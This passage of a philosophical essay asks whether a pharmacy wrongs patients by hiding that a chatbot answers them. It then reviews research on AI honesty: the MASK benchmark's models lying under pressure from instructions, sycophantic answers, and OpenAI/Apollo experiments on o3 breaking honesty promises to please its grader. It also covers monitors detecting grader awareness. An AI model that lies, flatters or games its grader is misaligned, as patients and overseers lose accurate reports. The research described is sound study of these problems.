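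Whether silence misleads a patient depends on what she would reasonably assume. Marchegiani thinks it reasonable to assume that a fluent stranger is human, because until recently only humans could hold a sophisticated conversation. That reason weakens every year. Once software answers most chats, a patient who opens an unmarked chat window should at least wonder whether a person is replying, and the pharmacy's silence will mislead her less. The photograph will mislead her as much as before, or more, because she may take it as a sign that this pharmacy still employs people to answer.

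### Deception about the speaker

In *Generative AI and Four Types of Deception*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Judith Simon distinguishes deception about what one is talking to from deception through false content. The patient's case involves only the first kind. On the traditional definition, deceiving someone requires intending to make them believe something false. A pharmacy has that intention if it picks a photograph because patients open up to a friendly face, but it may not if it installed a vendor's software and never looked at the default settings.

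Simon does not require deception to be intentional, and compares it with discrimination, which under some legal doctrines depends on a practice's effects rather than anyone's motives. Simon accepts that this makes the distinction between being deceived and making a mistake less clear. That distinction matters for the patient's complaint, because a pharmacy that never thought about the photograph has been careless with her, which is less bad than tricking her.

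In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) also defines deception without referring to intentions, partly because it is so hard to say whether an AI has any. On this account, an AI's statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to move the listener's beliefs about that question further from what she would endorse in "semi-ideal" conditions, where she has been given all the available relevant information and enough time to think it over. Tarsney does not assume that she reasons well, so researchers could in principle put people in roughly these conditions and see what they conclude.

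Under this definition, whether something is deceptive depends on the question being considered. "Yes, at that dose" is not deceptive about whether the two medicines are safe together, because it moves the patient towards what she would believe if she had all the evidence. But the photograph and the remark about another customer move her away from what she would then believe about who wrote the answer, so they are deceptive on that question even if nobody intended to deceive her.

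Tarsney argues for holding AI to a stricter standard than people. We tolerate a lot of mild deception from each other. A lawyer professes confidence in a client's innocence, and a car company advertises its safety award without mentioning that a rival won a more credible one. This does limited damage because we know roughly how people behave and can allow for it, and because few people are clever enough to take much advantage of the rest of us. Listeners don't understand AI systems as well, and one system can send a different message to each of millions of people at once.

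Most of that concerns persuasion, so it applies less to a chatbot that only gives correct answers about drugs. But Tarsney gives another reason for a stricter standard, taken from Evans and colleagues, which is that protecting an AI's right to lie may matter less than protecting a person's. Suppose a human pharmacist uses a false first name in the chat window because a customer once followed her home. She is misleading patients about herself, but hardly anyone would blame her. A chatbot can't be followed home, so it doesn't have this reason to mislead. A pharmacist may also keep her religion or her divorce private, even from patients who would trust her more or less if they knew, while a chatbot has no such private life to protect.

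### Hiding the label to improve belief

The most troublesome reply is that a label might make the patient's beliefs less accurate. On the earlier figures, a pharmacist's yes should raise her belief from 0.5 to 0.80. By assumption the chatbot is just as accurate, so if she mistakes it for Dan, she ends up at the correct 0.80. If a label leads her to treat it like the worse chatbot, she ends up at 0.60 and may leave out a medicine she needs. Under Tarsney's definition, the label even seems to be deceptive about the drugs, because it moves her away from what she would believe if she had seen the test results.

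Tarsney rejects this kind of benevolent concealment. A system designed to give people the beliefs that the evidence supports might hide evidence of vaccine side effects to preserve their correct belief that vaccines are generally safe. In practice, developers or regulators would have to decide which beliefs are rational. Tarsney would rather give listeners more information, such as which model wrote a text, what prompt produced it, and what the unedited output was.

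The pharmacy's equivalent is a label that includes the test results. A patient who reads that the answers are automated and as accurate as the pharmacists' can get back to 0.80 without believing that Dan is real. Some patients won't read the label and others won't believe it, so hiding the chatbot might still produce the best average belief about drugs. Experiments can measure how much people discount labelled answers. But even if the discount is large, a pharmacy that hides the chatbot has decided for the patient what she can cope with knowing, and it saves money if she doesn't find out. She could object to this even if she is glad of the result.

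Prejudice against a human author can justify hiding who wrote something, but that justification doesn't seem to extend to chatbots. Mary Ann Evans published her novels as George Eliot, and few readers today would say she wronged the public by letting it think a man had written them. If readers would have unfairly discounted a woman's work, she had a right to avoid their prejudice by using a man's name. In the comments on a philosophy blog, discussed below, one person calls the refusal to read AI-written work a form of identity discrimination, and another replies that you can't discriminate against something that isn't a person. The reply seems right if discrimination means an injustice to whoever is being judged. No chatbot has a claim to a fair hearing, so the remaining argument for hiding the AI's role is the patient's own interest in believing the truth, which the fuller label also serves.

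### What the false belief does to her choices

Marchegiani argues that the wrong is a loss of autonomy, the ability to act according to one's values. Everyone acts on some false beliefs, so Marchegiani offers two tests for which ones matter. Under the intention test, a false belief undermines a choice if the person needed to know the truth to do what she intended, as when someone who means to go to Oxford mistakenly boards a train for Cambridge. Under the materiality test, adapted from a 2015 British court ruling on what doctors must tell patients, a fact matters if a reasonable person in her position would take it into account.

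Marchegiani compares hidden chatbots with the "hi mum" fraud, in which a stranger texts a parent, pretends to be her child, and asks for money. The mother wants to help her child but pays a thief instead. This comparison makes the argument look stronger than it is, because the patient wanted an accurate answer and got one. A case in Marchegiani's footnote is closer to the patient's. A passenger bound for Oxford wrongly thinks the train continues to Manchester, but this mistake doesn't affect the choice to take it. Similarly, if Dan and the chatbot are equally accurate, the patient's mistake about Dan doesn't affect her decision to take the pills.

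But the patient makes other decisions during the conversation. In Marchegiani's example, a user called Smith reports spam through a help chat and, thinking she is talking to a person, answers questions about herself politely and at length. People tell each other things partly because they expect others to forget details and use judgement about the rest. The patient may mention to Dan that she drinks more than she should. If she had known that a company was storing the remark, she might have kept quiet, or she might have said more, since some things are less embarrassing to type to a machine. Either way, a reasonable person would want to know before deciding what to say.

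She also has to decide whether to get a second opinion. If she has already asked a chatbot at home and Dan gives the same answer, she may think a person has confirmed it. But if both chatbots run on the same model, the second answer may add little or no evidence. So the hidden chatbot can leave her overconfident about the drugs even though it is exactly as accurate as the pharmacist she thinks she has consulted.

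Politeness is a weaker example. Marchegiani says it makes sense only towards someone who can take offence, but many people say "please" to what they know is software, and anyone who wastes a "thank you" loses very little.

The two tests identify facts that matter to a choice, but they don't by themselves show that anyone has wronged the chooser. A passenger who misreads the departure board, for example, has nobody to complain about. Marchegiani's medical comparison helps to show when withholding a fact is a wrong. Doctors have to tell patients certain things because doctors know them and patients can't easily find them out. The pharmacy is in the same position regarding its chatbot, so a patient can complain even about its silence if the fact is material and the patient has no reason to suspect it.

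The court ruling also had a second part, which Marchegiani sets aside, about information the doctor should realise that this particular patient would want. This part applies when an AI denies being an AI, because a patient who asks whether she is talking to a real person has told the pharmacy that she wants to know.

### The protection she thinks she has

A patient who believes that a pharmacist called Dan answered her, when a chatbot did, also believes that Dan could get into trouble for the answer. On the assurance view, this is part of her reason for believing him, but Dan's accountability matters even if only reliability gives reasons for belief. Suppose a travel agent includes free insurance that no insurer has underwritten, and the holiday goes smoothly. The traveller has lost nothing, but she has spent two weeks without protection she thought she had, and she would be right to be angry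 with the agent. A patient who gets a true answer from the chatbot is in a similar position, because people want someone to be accountable for what they are told in case it turns out to be false.

How much protection the patient loses depends on the pharmacy. If it accepts the same liability for the chatbot as for its staff, and refers her to a pharmacist when she has doubts, she still has most of that protection. She lacks only an individual who risked his own reputation and licence on this answer.

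Deb Roy, who works on language and technology at MIT, thinks this missing individual matters a great deal. In a passage quoted by MIT News, Roy argues that the social, legal and reputational penalties that normally restrain speakers all require an agent who persists over time and whose future can get worse. A language model is not such an agent, but a pharmacy chain is, since it can lose customers and face lawsuits over wrong answers. Roy (2026), in *Words Without Consequence*, also fears that people will gradually learn to accept "words without ownership". If they do, they will have learned it as much from labelled chatbots as from hidden ones, so Roy's concern is a reason to worry about how much talk we hand over to machines, whether or not anyone hides it.

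Station announcements, which Elizabeth Fricker used as an example of fake testimony, are a good test of this argument. Some passengers must mistake the recorded voice for a live announcer, and the railway clearly doesn't wrong them. But they rely on the railway to know where its trains are, and the railway is responsible for the announcement however it is made. They also don't suppose that the announcer has thought about their particular journeys.

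The pharmacy's reply "Yes, at that dose" could be much like a station announcement if the patient assumes that somebody there looks up pairs of drugs in a table. It is less like one if she has mentioned her bad kidneys and the reply begins "I've thought about that." She then believes that a trained person has considered her case, and she may stop worrying for that reason. The excuse that works for the railway gets weaker the more the answer seems to depend on somebody's judgement about her.

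### Respect and complaints

A hidden chatbot might also insult the patient. *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity* (van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen, 2025) begins with Stephen Darwall's example of a man standing on your foot. You can demand that he move without winning his sympathy or arguing that the world would be better if he did. He respects you by treating the demand as one he must answer. In making it, you also recognise him as someone who can understand demands and make them of you. Apologies and everyday courtesies express the same mutual recognition.

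A chatbot cannot recognize a person as an equal in return, so on one view anyone who treats a chatbot as an equal lowers herself. Proponents of this view compare her to the Roman senators who, in the legend of Incitatus, were supposed to heed the advice of a horse that Caligula wanted to make consul.

Van der Rijt and colleagues' argument about self-respect fits a user who knows she is talking to an AI better than one who is deceived. They say that a display of misplaced respect offends one's dignity even when it is unintentional, but they give no example in which someone is simply fooled and the display still seems degrading. The legend of Incitatus is surely humiliating because the senators knew he was a horse, whereas the patient thinks Dan is a person. Someone who says "excuse me" to a shop dummy has made a mistake, but it is hard to see what dignity she has lost.

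One could instead direct the argument at the pharmacy, which drew courtesy and gratitude from the patient knowing that they would reach nobody. This does slight her, though only a little when she just wants a fact. Van der Rijt and colleagues see no harm in using chatbots to look up plain information, such as the weather in Oslo for the next two hours. They object when people ask chatbots for something that needs judgement, such as which sources on the Middle East are reliable, or how much work is compatible with not neglecting one's family.

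Complaints offer the strongest case for the view that hidden AI speech can wrong a listener even when it is true. Suppose a pharmacy gives a patient the wrong pills and she writes to complain. An unlabelled chatbot refunds her and adds, "I'm so sorry, that must have been frightening." The refund is real and the pills probably did frighten her, but she also wanted someone at the pharmacy to recognise that it had treated her badly, and no one there has read her message. If the chatbot had been labelled as an AI, she could have taken the refund and then insisted on speaking to the manager. It is also doubtful that everything the chatbot said was true, because nobody was sorry.

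### Counterfeit people

Daniel Dennett was concerned more with the harm to society than with the harm to the individual listener. In an Atlantic essay quoted in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, he called AI systems that pass for human "counterfeit people" and "the most dangerous artifacts in human history", and wanted the law to forbid making them. A post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions reconstructs his reasoning as follows. We readily trust anything that behaves like a person, so once counterfeits are common, we will have to check everyone we deal with and may eventually be unable to. The companies that own the systems can use our trust to manipulate us, and many people will give up and become passive, which would endanger democracy.

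Most of those steps involve manipulation or misinformation, and a chatbot that gives accurate information about drugs involves neither. It contributes only to the first problem, that people can no longer assume they are talking to a person.

The post also cites a distinction drawn by a commenter on another blog, Tim Worstall, between two kinds of counterfeit coin. Some contained too little precious metal, so they cheated whoever accepted them. Others were good coins that someone other than the sovereign had made, and they threatened the sovereign's power more than they harmed the people who accepted them. A true answer from a hidden chatbot seems more like the second kind. If the patient wants only the information, it is as useful to her as Dan's answer.

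Unlike silver, a banknote is valuable because of who issued it, so even a perfect copy is worthless to anyone who needs the bank to honour it. The patient's answer is like silver in one respect and like a banknote in another. The information is equally useful whoever supplies it, but any expectation that a pharmacist will take responsibility for it depends on a pharmacist having given it.

Fisher (2024), in *Something AI Should Tell You*, explains how hidden AI text could damage the practice of assertion, which is possible only because listeners expect speakers to be sincere. The practice survives a fair number of liars, but Fisher thinks it might not survive large amounts of text from systems that are under no pressure to be sincere and have no interest in preserving it. If listeners couldn't tell which statements came from people, they would stop expecting sincerity from anyone.

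Fisher admits that this is speculative, and it is not obvious why true statements would wear the practice out. The most likely way is through discovery. A patient who finds out that Dan never existed learns that her pharmacy pretends, but not that the chatbot was accurate, so the next real pharmacist she writes to will have a harder time persuading her of anything. The pharmacy has profited from a habit of trust that human pharmacists built up, while they and their patients suffer the damage. One hidden chatbot does very little of this damage, but that is a weak defence, just as it is for one passenger who dodges a train fare.

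The damage is more direct with opinions. Fisher points out that if we found that bots were spreading some view about architecture or voting reform, we could discount it, because bots don't get a vote. Suppose a hundred hidden chatbots write to the council that the village pharmacy should stay open. Even if they are right, they have misled the council about how many residents want it to.

### Listeners who don't mind

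Some people say they don't care who or what wrote the words they read. The philosopher Maarten Boudry reports in *Show Us the Prompts* (Quillette, 2026) that the economist Tyler Cowen expects hardly anyone to care before long. The writer Richard Hanania already doesn't, with a possible exception for memoirs. Suppose the patient feels the same way about answers from a pharmacy, and when she finds out about Dan, she says she doesn't mind because the answer was right.

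The listener has been deceived about who wrote to her, but it is hard to see what complaint she could have, and the pharmacy also passes the intention test. She could still have a complaint under the materiality test, which depends on what a reasonable person would want to know. That seems to be a fault in the test when it is used to decide whether the pharmacy wronged her in particular. The argument from respect doesn't depend on her wishes, because it is based on the view that self-respect is a duty, but it was already weak for someone who didn't know she was talking to software.

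The argument about missing protection still partly holds. A customer who doesn't care which plumber mends her boiler usually assumes that the firm will come back if it leaks. Similarly, the patient may be indifferent between people and machines only because she assumes that someone is responsible for both. She might mind a great deal if she knew that the pharmacy disclaimed responsibility for the chatbot. The argument about the shared practice also holds, because any damage mostly harms other people, and she can't waive their complaints.

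The pharmacy also has to choose one policy for all its patients without knowing which of them care whether they are talking to a chatbot. A label at the top of the window barely inconveniences the patients who don't care, whereas hiding the chatbot deprives the others of something they wanted to know. Indifference can hardly excuse denying the chatbot is an AI when a patient asks, because people rarely ask a question when they don't care about the answer.

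Hiding the AI is different when the listener has consented in advance. *The Human-or-Machine Matter* (2023) suggests that concealment might be justified when a system trains people, such as therapists, to deal with other people. A trainee may learn more if she can't tell whether her practice client is real. If she agreed to this when she joined the course, nobody has imposed a false belief on her. Someone might say that Dan is a similarly harmless character. Evan Selinger answers a similar defence of human-like bots in *The Precautionary Approach to AI*, on the Blog of the APA. A filmgoer chooses to watch a film and knows that the monster can't reach her, but a bot adapts to its user and the conversation has no natural end, so meaningful consent to the illusion is harder. If the bot is hidden, the user can't consent to it at all.

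### AI text under a person's name

People also send AI-written text as their own, in which case a human at least claims the words. Sahebi and Montefiore (2026), in *People are using AI to communicate without disclosing it*, compare two cases. In one, you use ChatGPT to tidy your meeting notes, a colleague admires their clarity, and you don't mention ChatGPT. In the other, your mother's best friend gives a moving eulogy at her funeral, and you later discover that an AI wrote all of it.

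They consider both cases deceptive. The colleague thinks the notes show your skill at writing clearly. You may have that skill, but the notes don't show it. They think this is objectionable but probably permissible, because the stakes are so low. People don't usually disclose using a spell-checker either, though using one secretly in a spelling bee would be deceptive. The eulogy matters more. The friend may have loved your mother, and every sentence may be true, but you took the speech as an expression of that love, and it wasn't one. The Prindle Institute's *ChatGPT and Emotional Outsourcing* discusses a similar case, a ChatGPT-written letter that Vanderbilt sent to its students after a shooting at another university.

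Sahebi and Montefiore explain the difference by distinguishing between endorsing a text and authoring it. A person who presents AI text as her own implies that she did both. They allow that a friend too grief-stricken to write might be justified in using AI without saying so, although the deception would still count against doing this.

Fisher seems to disagree. Fisher says that when someone pastes ChatGPT's text into a post and adopts it as her own, it becomes a genuine part of her expression, and there is no argument for labelling it. The two views are compatible if they answer different questions. Fisher is discussing whose speech it is, and a person who adopts the text makes it hers, so others may hold her to it. But adopting the text doesn't change how it was produced. If listeners take the words as evidence of the speaker's feelings, skill or effort, her later endorsement doesn't provide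 that evidence.

Eric Schwitzgebel makes a similar point even about arguments, calling human authorship evidence about evidence. In a blog post quoted in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), he says that a reader with little time has more reason to take an argument seriously if an expert chose its words than if the expert only assented to a model's version. He doubts that assent is a good substitute for writing, because someone reading a draft easily lets an approximate word pass, and experts choosing their words respond to more than they are aware of. In the discussion under the post, Dale Miller fairly objects that publication in a leading journal is such strong evidence of a paper's quality that it hardly matters who wrote it.

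Another commenter there had always assumed that a difficult passage by a human author would make sense after enough effort, but lost that confidence when reading a draft written by Claude. Boudry argues that AI prose exploits this sort of charity. So even if a hidden AI essay is correct throughout, its readers may give it hours of patience that they meant for a person. Paul Graham, a start-up investor, seems to feel cheated in a similar way. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, he says that an AI-written email signed by a human "feels like being lied to".

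Such reactions depend on what people currently expect. Audiences know that presidents have speechwriters, so they don't feel tricked by a good inaugural address. If everyone assumed that AI drafts most business emails, signing one would imply only that the sender agreed with it, and Graham would have less to resent. Expectations about eulogies will probably change more slowly.

If a pharmacist checks an AI's answer before endorsing it, the patient can get nearly everything she would have got had he written it himself, since she didn't need the wording to be his. A long message about side effects is riskier, because he might approve "rarely" where he would have written "sometimes", and that difference will affect what she does. Even if he signs the drafts without reading them, she at least has a real person to complain to, which she didn't have with Dan.

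## Tests of models: how accurate and how sincere AI speakers are

The example of the pharmacy that invented Dan assumes that its chatbot is exactly as accurate as its pharmacists. That would be true of some real systems, but others are much less accurate, and only testing can show which are which. Tests can measure how often a system answers a given kind of question correctly. They can also show, with more difficulty, whether it changes its answers when it has a reason to mislead.

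### Accuracy on voting rules

Voting rules make a good test because officials publish the right answers. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, a firm working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven AI products voters' questions, using the wording of common Google searches. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics in an October sample stated a wrong or outdated fact. In 5.9% of answers, the mistake could have misled a voter, for example into going to vote on the wrong day. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) describes one case in which Anthropic's Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

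Error rates varied widely around the average. Claude was wrong or outdated on one voting question in three, Microsoft's Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. If all seven products answered about equally often, the other four (three from Google, plus Perplexity) must have averaged about 7%. So a voter who knows only that an AI told her the deadline should expect a wrong answer about one time in seven. Learning which AI it was could change that to one in three or to about one in fourteen.

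Even knowing which product is speaking may not be enough to decide how far to trust it. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports Anthropic's objection that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the website. Gardner reports a difference by language, with 32% of voting questions in Spanish getting a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. A refusal is better than a false deadline, but it leaves Spanish speakers with less help than English speakers get from the same product.

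In a harder test, the Washington Post asked six popular chatbots for a guide to every race and candidate at an address in each US county (Schaul and Duncan, 2026, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*). 48% of the time, the chatbots failed to say which congressional district the address was in. ChatGPT listed a Missouri Senate race that wasn't on the ballot. Many of the errors came from inaccurate websites that the chatbots cited, which themselves seemed to be partly AI-generated.

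That last finding complicates the advice to prefer a chatbot that looks things up. Reynolds predicts that each addition to a model will help only with tasks that need it. Access to records should therefore help when the model lacks a record, and feedback from human raters should improve its conversation before its accuracy. A registration deadline is the kind of fact a model should look up. But Reynolds also requires the source of correction to be sufficiently independent. When a chatbot reads a page written by another chatbot, its source is up to date but hardly independent. The pharmacy's drug database is a much more independent source, provided that the software consults it.

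### Accuracy in forecasting

Forecasting is a different sort of test because nobody can look up the answer when the question is asked. Metaculus runs tournaments in which bots and professional forecasters estimate the chances of real events. In the spring 2026 round, it scored 173 bots on 297 questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that in the next round, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. This is a statistical tie, since chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time if the two teams were equally good.

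The bots trailed the professionals by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 but by only 1.25 in spring 2026, so opinions of AI forecasters formed in 2025 are out of date. The 2026 tie doesn't prove that the teams are equally good, since scores vary a great deal from question to question, and four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

The tie also applies only to the best bots. When Wilson combined all 274 bots into one team, that team lost to the professionals by 12.08 points. A listener who hears that AI now forecasts as well as professionals and then consults whichever bot is available may get much worse forecasts.

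Another comparison supports the same conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* concludes that the best models are now probably level with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction. A rebuttal, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, points out that the human scores date from July 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a motive to object, but the objection is reasonable. It doesn't apply to the Metaculus tournament, though, because the humans and the bots competed in the same season.

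Systems called "AI" include one that gets a third of voting questions wrong and a team of bots that can keep up with professional forecasters. It would be strange to trust both equally, just as nobody trusts all people equally. The patient with a question about drug interactions asks whether the person answering is a pharmacist, not how reliable people are on the subject. The equivalent question about a chatbot is how this system, with this database and these instructions, has done on questions like hers.

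### Separating ignorance from insincerity

An error rate doesn't explain why a chatbot makes errors. If it tells the patient that a dangerous drug combination is safe, it may lack better information, much like an ignorant pharmacist. Or it may give the right answer to everyone except the customers of a company that wants to sell the drug, which is closer to lying.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, designed a test to distinguish lies from mistakes. In the pharmacy example, it would work roughly as follows. The researchers ask the model several times, in neutral terms, whether the two medicines are safe together, and add related questions to check whether its answers fit. They treat consistent answers as the model's belief and, if the answers conflict, record that it has no belief on the matter. Next they put the model under pressure, perhaps by instructing it to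 protect sales of the new drug, and ask again. By the test's standard, a model that changes its answer from "no" to "yes" has lied, while one that wrongly says "yes" both times is honest but ignorant.

Ren and colleagues ran the full set of 1,500 such cases, all on verifiable facts, on 30 models. None was openly honest in more than 46% of cases. Grok 2 lied in 63%, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Models trained with more computing power knew more facts but tended to lie more often under pressure, which is a good reason not to treat a high knowledge score as evidence of honesty.

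Newer results are more mixed. On Scale Labs' leaderboard for the *MASK* benchmark, honesty scores range from 42.4 to 96.3 out of 100. Claude Sonnet 4, set to reason before it answers, scored 95.3, and Mistral Medium 3 scored 42.6. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 82.1 with reasoning and 72.3 without it, so one setting can change a model's apparent honesty by about ten points. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* describes seven further runs on recent models. Most fitted the old pattern, in which honesty falls as computing power rises, but two scored far higher for honesty than that pattern predicts and were also among the most accurate.

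The scores overstate how often models plainly say what they believe, because the leaderboard counts everything except a lie as honest, including evasive replies and cases in which the model has no stable belief. Scale Labs puts the share of such cases at roughly 25% to 35%, so a model with a score of 96 may have plainly said what it believed in only 61% to 71% of cases. Most of us would not call a person 96% honest if they dodged a third of the awkward questions. Still, evasion is often harmless, and "ask your doctor" may be the best thing a chatbot can tell a patient.

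In another way, the scores are too harsh. People wrote the cases to provoke lies and tested them on several models while writing them, so GPT-4o's lie rate of 44.5% is very weak evidence of how often it lied to ordinary users. In about a third of the leaderboard's cases, the model's task is to continue a draft that contains falsehoods or to write disinformation. A user who asks for propaganda and gets it hasn't been deceived, although the people who later read it may be.

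In another 27% of cases, the ones that should worry the patient most, the model's standing instructions privately give it the facts and encourage it to tell the user something different. A pharmacy could do this by mentioning a recall in the instructions and adding that customers mustn't be alarmed. If the chatbot complies, most of the blame belongs to the pharmacy, as it would if a manager had told a new assistant to keep quiet. But the patient is still misinformed, and the chatbot's good record on ordinary questions would not have warned her. Ren and colleagues count only explicit falsehoods, so the benchmark would also miss the pharmacy's easiest option, which is to have the chatbot leave out the recall.

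### What these tests assume about belief

Ren and colleagues define a model's belief as the answer it gives to factual questions when nobody is pressuring it to deceive, provided that it answers related questions consistently. For example, a model that believes Paris is the capital of France should also direct a traveller to Paris when she asks the way to the French capital. They don't try to settle whether models believe things as people do.

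We judge people's beliefs in a similar way, by what they say when they have nothing to gain and by whether the rest of their behaviour fits. But a model that training has taught to repeat a convenient falsehood everywhere will pass the test as honest, because it will say the same thing with and without pressure. A human propagandist who never stopped pretending would pass too, although we'd still want to say he was lying.

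It is also debatable whether a model that changes its answer is lying or playing a part it was given. Ren and colleagues point out that models often admit afterwards that they lied, but this is weaker evidence of lying than it might seem, because training also shapes how models describe their own conduct.

Someone who cares only about reliability can leave that question open. If a chatbot's answers about drugs change when its instructions mention sales, they are worse evidence in a shop that wants to sell drugs, whether or not the change was a lie. On the assurance view, reliability isn't enough, and sincerity may require a speaker to be prepared to answer for what it says. Consistency under pressure doesn't show that a chatbot is prepared to answer for anything.

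### Pleasing the listener and pleasing the grader

Pressure can also come from the listener. Suppose the patient writes, "I've taken both for a week and I feel great, so it's fine, isn't it?" A chatbot that tends to please users will be more likely to agree. Ren and colleagues cite earlier work by Perez and others in which models changed their answers to suit different audiences. The patient would find this flattery hard to detect because she supplied the pressure herself and the reply confirms what she already thought. If the pharmacy tested its chatbot only on neutrally worded questions, the published error rates wouldn't apply to her question.

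During training, though, the approval that shapes a model comes from a grader, the process that scores its answers. A model might learn to aim for high scores even when its users or developers want something else. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). Reward-seeking is hard to observe because a model that tries to be honest and one that tries to score well will behave identically as long as the grader rewards honesty.

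The researchers change what the model believes about the grader and test whether its behaviour changes too. They train two copies of one model, each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the second copy's documents, these preferences are swapped. If the documents had described only the grader, a model might have inferred that its users wanted the same thing and changed its behaviour for their sake. Giving the grader and the leadership opposite preferences rules this out. To check the method, the researchers tried it on models deliberately trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

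They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. In one task, the model had to choose between keeping a promise of honesty to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the job. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The effect of what the model had learned about the grader thus grew from 16 percentage points to 78 between the two versions.

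These were research versions, and the o3 that the public used had further training. The trend was stronger on some tasks than others. But Højmark and colleagues found something similar in another model, gpt-oss-120b. The unmodified model's behaviour shifted towards the grader's preference by 33 percentage points on average, compared with 86 points in versions that others had trained to cheat on tests for reward.

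A late version of o3 resembles a student who has worked out what the examiner likes. Such a student can be an excellent source on subjects where the examiner knows the answers, since the surest way to please her is to be right. The student is less reliable where the examiner can't tell a right answer from a plausible one. A grader can often check a computer program by running it, but may have no good way to check whether two drugs are safe for a particular patient with bad kidneys. Faulkner was suspicious of testimony in general because of this gap between speakers' aims and listeners' aims. With people, we have some idea of the usual motives, such as money or embarrassment, but a patient is unlikely to think of a grader that influenced the AI before the conversation began.

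Reward-seeking also casts doubt on the honesty scores. If a model recognises a test and expects honesty to earn a high mark, it will be honest for as long as the test lasts. Højmark and colleagues quote a model that reasons it should side with the users because graders will reward that. They used training to change the models' beliefs partly because a model might treat a preference stated in the prompt as a trap. Reading a model's reasoning can also miss this problem. They cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never put the thought into words.

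### What an AI says about itself

People treat chatbots' statements about drugs or history as worth checking, but many dismiss a chatbot's statement that it finds a problem interesting. Petruzella (2025) argues in *The Inconsistency Critique* that we have no principled reason for this difference. The argument relies on a distinction between sources of information and informants, which Miranda Fricker (not Elizabeth Fricker) took from Edward Craig. With a source of information, such as a thermometer, we check only whether it works. An informant is someone we argue with, whose corrections we accept and whose evasions annoy us. Petruzella says we treat chatbots as informants on almost every subject, but stop when they describe their inner states, where believing them might create moral obligations.

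Petruzella compares this to the injustice of believing a speaker less because of the group she belongs to. The claim is only that we owe a chatbot's statements about having feelings the same unprejudiced evaluation as other statements, not that we should believe them.

One could reply that we already take some of a chatbot's self-descriptions seriously, such as "I'm uncertain about this." Petruzella accepts this but finds it suspicious that we listen to the reports that are useful to us and ignore the ones that might be morally inconvenient. A less suspicious explanation is that we can check some reports and not others. If a chatbot says it is 90% sure of each of a thousand answers, anyone can count how many were right. Nobody knows how to do this for "I find this interesting", so the chatbot can't build up a record on it, and its record on questions about drugs doesn't carry over. People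 who think only reliability counts would treat a human speaker the same way if nobody had any independent way to judge that person's feelings. With humans, though, each of us at least knows our own feelings firsthand.

Training makes it even harder to trust what a model says about its own consciousness. Petruzella describes a "credibility trap" in which the model's statements are suspect whether developers trained it to deny that it is conscious, to claim that it is, or to express uncertainty.

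In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) looked for the source of language models' standard denial of consciousness. She could do this because the developers of two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo 2, had published their training data and saved versions from many stages of training. Šekrst examined 66 versions from the initial training on text and three stages of OLMo 2's later training, collecting about 90,000 continuations. The denial was almost entirely missing from the initial collections of text but common in the small set of example dialogues that people had selected for later training. For OLMo 2, that set contained roughly 0.6 billion words and pieces of words, compared with 4 trillion in the first phase.

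The example dialogues made the model speak as an AI by default, and training on preferences then suppressed its claims to be conscious. The result was still fragile, and when asked to write its own diary, the finished model described an ordinary human day. When Šekrst removed the hidden formatting that marks whose turn it is to speak, most of the trained self-description disappeared. This had a bigger effect than any rewording of the question.

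Šekrst concludes that these statements fail two conditions on testimony. A statement is evidence about a model's inner states only if it is about the model that produces it and the state it reports helped cause it. The early versions fail the first condition because their "I" comes from text by and about people. The later versions' answers depend on how the question is framed and show no dependence on an inner state. A trained "no, I'm not conscious" is therefore no better as evidence than a trained "yes".

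This argument doesn't discredit a chatbot's answers about drugs, though those also come from its training. Pharmacologists wrote about the drugs after studying what they did, so the drugs' real effects helped to determine the text that the model learned from. But nobody who wrote the example dialogues had examined the model's inner states, because, as Šekrst notes, nobody has that kind of access. So the facts about the model's experience, if there are any, apparently don't affect what it says about that experience.

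The models in this study had at most 1.4 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading systems, and Šekrst doesn't claim that larger models must be the same. A model would be evidence against the conclusion if its self-descriptions stayed the same however people asked, and if that consistency wasn't just another effect of training. Petruzella's demand for unprejudiced evaluation seems right to that extent, since anyone who refused to listen to AI speakers at all would miss this evidence if it appeared.

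The patient probably has no reason to ask about the chatbot's feelings, but she may well rely on "I've checked this against the interactions database." A model can learn to produce this statement about itself without having checked anything. Unlike a claim about experience, the statement can be compared with the software's record of which databases it opened.

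## How listeners respond when told that the speaker is an AI

The argument for hiding that the pharmacy's answers came from a chatbot depended on the assumption that the patient would believe a labelled answer less than it deserved. With the invented figures, the label lowered her confidence in the answer from 0.80 to 0.60. Researchers have measured real drops in belief by showing people the same words under different labels.

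### Labels on political arguments

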